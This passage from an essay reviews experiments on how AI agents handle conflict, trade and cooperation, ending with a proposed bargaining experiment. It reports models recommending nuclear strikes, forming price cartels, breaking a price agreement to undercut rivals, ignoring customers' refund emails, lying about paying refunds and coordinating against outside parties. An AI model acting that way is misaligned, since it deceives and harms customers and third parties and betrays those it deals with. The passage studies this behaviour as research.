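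The models' answers varied too much between runs and with wording to reflect a settled preference for war or peace. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions. In otherwise identical situations, seven of the eight models were most willing to recommend nuclear options when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues also describe *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommended a strike far less often if they reasoned in Japanese.

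Some older experiments avoid the problem of wording by using agents that can't read. Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), trained pairs of simple agents to gather apples. Each agent earned a reward only for its own apples. It could also fire a beam that removed the other agent from the game for a while, which earned nothing directly but left more apples for the one that fired. The agents learned to leave each other alone when apples were plentiful and to attack more when they were scarce. They had no way to talk, pay each other or agree on a division, so the experiment shows how selfish agents behave when they can't make a deal.

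### Honest trade, fraud and cartels

Agents seem to trade quite well when the rules prevent theft. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which some agents shopped for customers and others sold for restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each shopping agent had to get its customer everything on a list at the lowest price. Every experiment ran five times, with models such as GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

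A purchase that met all the customer's needs was worth twice the average price of the goods, and any other purchase was worth nothing. The customer's gain was this value minus the price paid. For a meal that usually costs $11, a customer who paid $10 gained $12 if it was the right meal and lost $10 if it wasn't. When the market showed each customer the three most suitable businesses, the best models came close to the highest total gain possible. They did worse when they had to search for themselves. With a hundred search results instead of three, customers' gains fell by 4% for GPT-4o and by 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.

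The agents also tended to accept the first offer, which made answering quickly 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as offering something better. This shows carelessness rather than conflict. The market handled all the payments, and nobody could seize a restaurant. So the experiment shows that agents can find gains from trade once property is secure, which few people doubted.

Agents that run competing businesses have more chances to cheat. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a simulation in which each model manages a vending machine for a year. In one version, several models compete in the same place and can send each other emails and money. According to TechFeed, a model's score depends only on its final bank balance, and the models know that their rivals are AIs but not which models they are.

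GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 played this game in July 2026. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14 (TechCrunch, quoted in Reece, 2026).

A seller could earn more by undercutting the others by a cent. If each machine gets a third of the customers at $2.15, each seller earns about 22 cents for every customer on the street. If one seller drops to $2.14 and everyone buys from the cheapest machine, that seller earns 64 cents per customer, almost three times as much. The other sellers couldn't sue, and they had already promised not to cut their prices. Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

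Cheating customers was less clearly profitable. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that over six runs Opus 5 paid its customers only $8.54 in refunds, while Sol paid $655 and still won. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned, as Holmes's bad man would, that it could save money by ignoring refund emails because there was no clear penalty. A model that broke its word to rivals could still treat its customers better than the others did, so it isn't enough to ask whether a model is "honest".

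Results also vary between model releases. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that three earlier Claude models formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds, and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, but did neither of the other things. Andon Labs' later *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that some of the old behaviour returned. Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies, and in another set of business simulations it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

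A cartel is a compromise among sellers, so these agents do sometimes settle instead of competing, but their customers pay higher prices and have no say in the arrangement. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that many AI agents had coordinated with one another against an outside party. Cooperation between agents can therefore harm those outside it.

### Contracts, mediators and punishment

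In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Giorgio Piatti, Zhijing Jin and colleagues tested whether AI agents could share a resource without ruining it. Five agents fished in a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. The fish left each month double, up to that limit, so the agents can take 50 tonnes a month between them indefinitely. If they take 60 tonnes two months in a row, the stock recovers to only 80 and then 40. The researchers tested 15 models, each playing all five agents. Most ruined the lake, and even the best sustained its resources for the full year in fewer than 54% of runs. The agents overfished more when they couldn't talk to each other.

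More reasoning doesn't seem to solve this. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had models play a game much like the one Fehr and Gächter gave to students, except that each player could choose between a group with punishment and a group without it. Some ordinary models kept cooperation high, but OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before they answer, struggled to. Ordinary models may be imitating decent people, while working out its own interest may lead a model to leave the cost to others.

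Barnett's argument relies on institutions that make cooperation worthwhile, not on agents being well-behaved. *CoopEval* (2026) compares several such institutions. When recent models met only once, they consistently cheated in games like the prisoner's dilemma. The paper also tests what happens when models play repeatedly, see each other's reputations, hand their decisions to a mediator, or sign contracts that transfer money depending on what each player does. Contracts and mediators worked best. Repeated play worked much less well when the models kept meeting different partners.

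A similar result holds for agents trained to be selfish. In *Get It in Writing* (2022), Phillip Christoffersen, Andreas Haupt and Dylan Hadfield-Menell trained agents to maximise their own rewards in games where selfish play usually harms everyone. When the agents could make binding offers to pay each other for certain behaviour, their total rewards rose.

These results are some of the most encouraging for the argument for peace, because the agents didn't need to care about one another. But the researchers supplied the enforcement. An agent could refuse to sign a contract, but it couldn't bribe the court, hide its money or attack whoever collected the payments. The experiments support the claim that selfish agents will use good institutions, but they don't show whether such agents could build or defend them.

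*Artificial Leviathan* (2024), by Gordon Dai, Weijia Zhang and colleagues, comes closer to testing that. They put language-model agents in a world without a government, where each could farm, trade or rob its neighbours. At first the agents often robbed each other. Over time they submitted to one ruler, and the society became peaceful. Thomas Hobbes described the same change in *Leviathan* in 1651, and the models were presumably trained on his book, so they may have been reproducing his account. Even if we take the result at face value, a society with one ruler over everyone is no longer a competitive world, so it isn't the kind of order that Barnett predicts.

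### Roles, prompts and stakes

Most of these agents were selfish because researchers told them to be. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), for example, gave each seller the "primary objective" of making as much profit as possible for its company. An agent that follows such an instruction may be obedient rather than self-interested, and measurements of whether models want anything for themselves are still weak.

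Payne also gave the models characters to play. One was a young president anxious not to look weak, and the other was an experienced leader with a taste for dramatic gestures. In some scenarios, he told the aggressor that the opportunity might not come again. A model that attacked may have been playing its part well. Payne replies that the roles can't explain everything, because each model kept its own style whichever side it played. But the roles could still have made all three models more warlike.

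The agents in these experiments had nothing they valued at stake. A model that loses a simulated war runs again the next day with the same weights. This could make agents too reckless or too generous, since they lose nothing they value by being defeated or by sharing. When one model plays every side, as in Rivera's eight nations and the fishing lake, the players also share habits of reasoning, so we learn little about how they would judge an agent that reasons differently.

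Hadfield and Koh wrote in 2025 that there were few tests of how AI agents perform in groups, and warned that small differences between human and AI behaviour could become large once many agents respond to each other. There are more tests now, but the warning still applies, because we can't learn much about a world with millions of agents from twenty-one games between two players.

### A better experiment

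A better test would make settlement possible and then vary the things that are supposed to prevent it. Suppose two agents dispute a budget of computing time worth 1, and a fight costs each of them 0.1 unless the researchers change the cost. Either agent can make offers, accept them or fight. The models of bargaining make definite predictions:

| Conditions | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Both know each other's strength and can make binding deals | No fights |
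| One agent has an equal chance of being strong (0.8 to win) or weak (0.4), its rival can't tell which, and the rival makes a single offer | Fights in half of disputes |
| The same, but a fight costs each agent 0.25 | No fights |
| One agent's chance of winning will soon fall sharply, and promises don't bind | That agent attacks at once |
| The same, but promises bind | No fights |

If agents fought as often in the first condition as in the second, hidden information would not be causing the fights. If they never fought in any condition, that would suggest their training had made them polite, not that they were bargaining rationally.

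The agents should come from several developers, and each should face both copies of itself and different agents. Researchers could train some agents to increase their own holdings instead of telling them to, and make each agent's later runs depend on its earlier winnings, so that a loss would carry over. They should describe the same payoffs as a war, as a business dispute and as plain numbers, because an agent that fights only when the payoffs are described as a war is probably acting out a story.

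The number of runs matters because fights may be rare. If 300 disputes in a row end without a fight, we can be about 95% confident that the true rate of fights is below 1%. After 20 peaceful disputes, it could still be as high as 14%.

Finally, some runs should include a third agent that is too weak to do much damage and owns something the other two want. The researchers would record whether anyone fought and what the weak agent has left at the end. In other runs, they could remove the built-in court and let the agents spend part of their budget building one, which the strongest agent would be free to take over.
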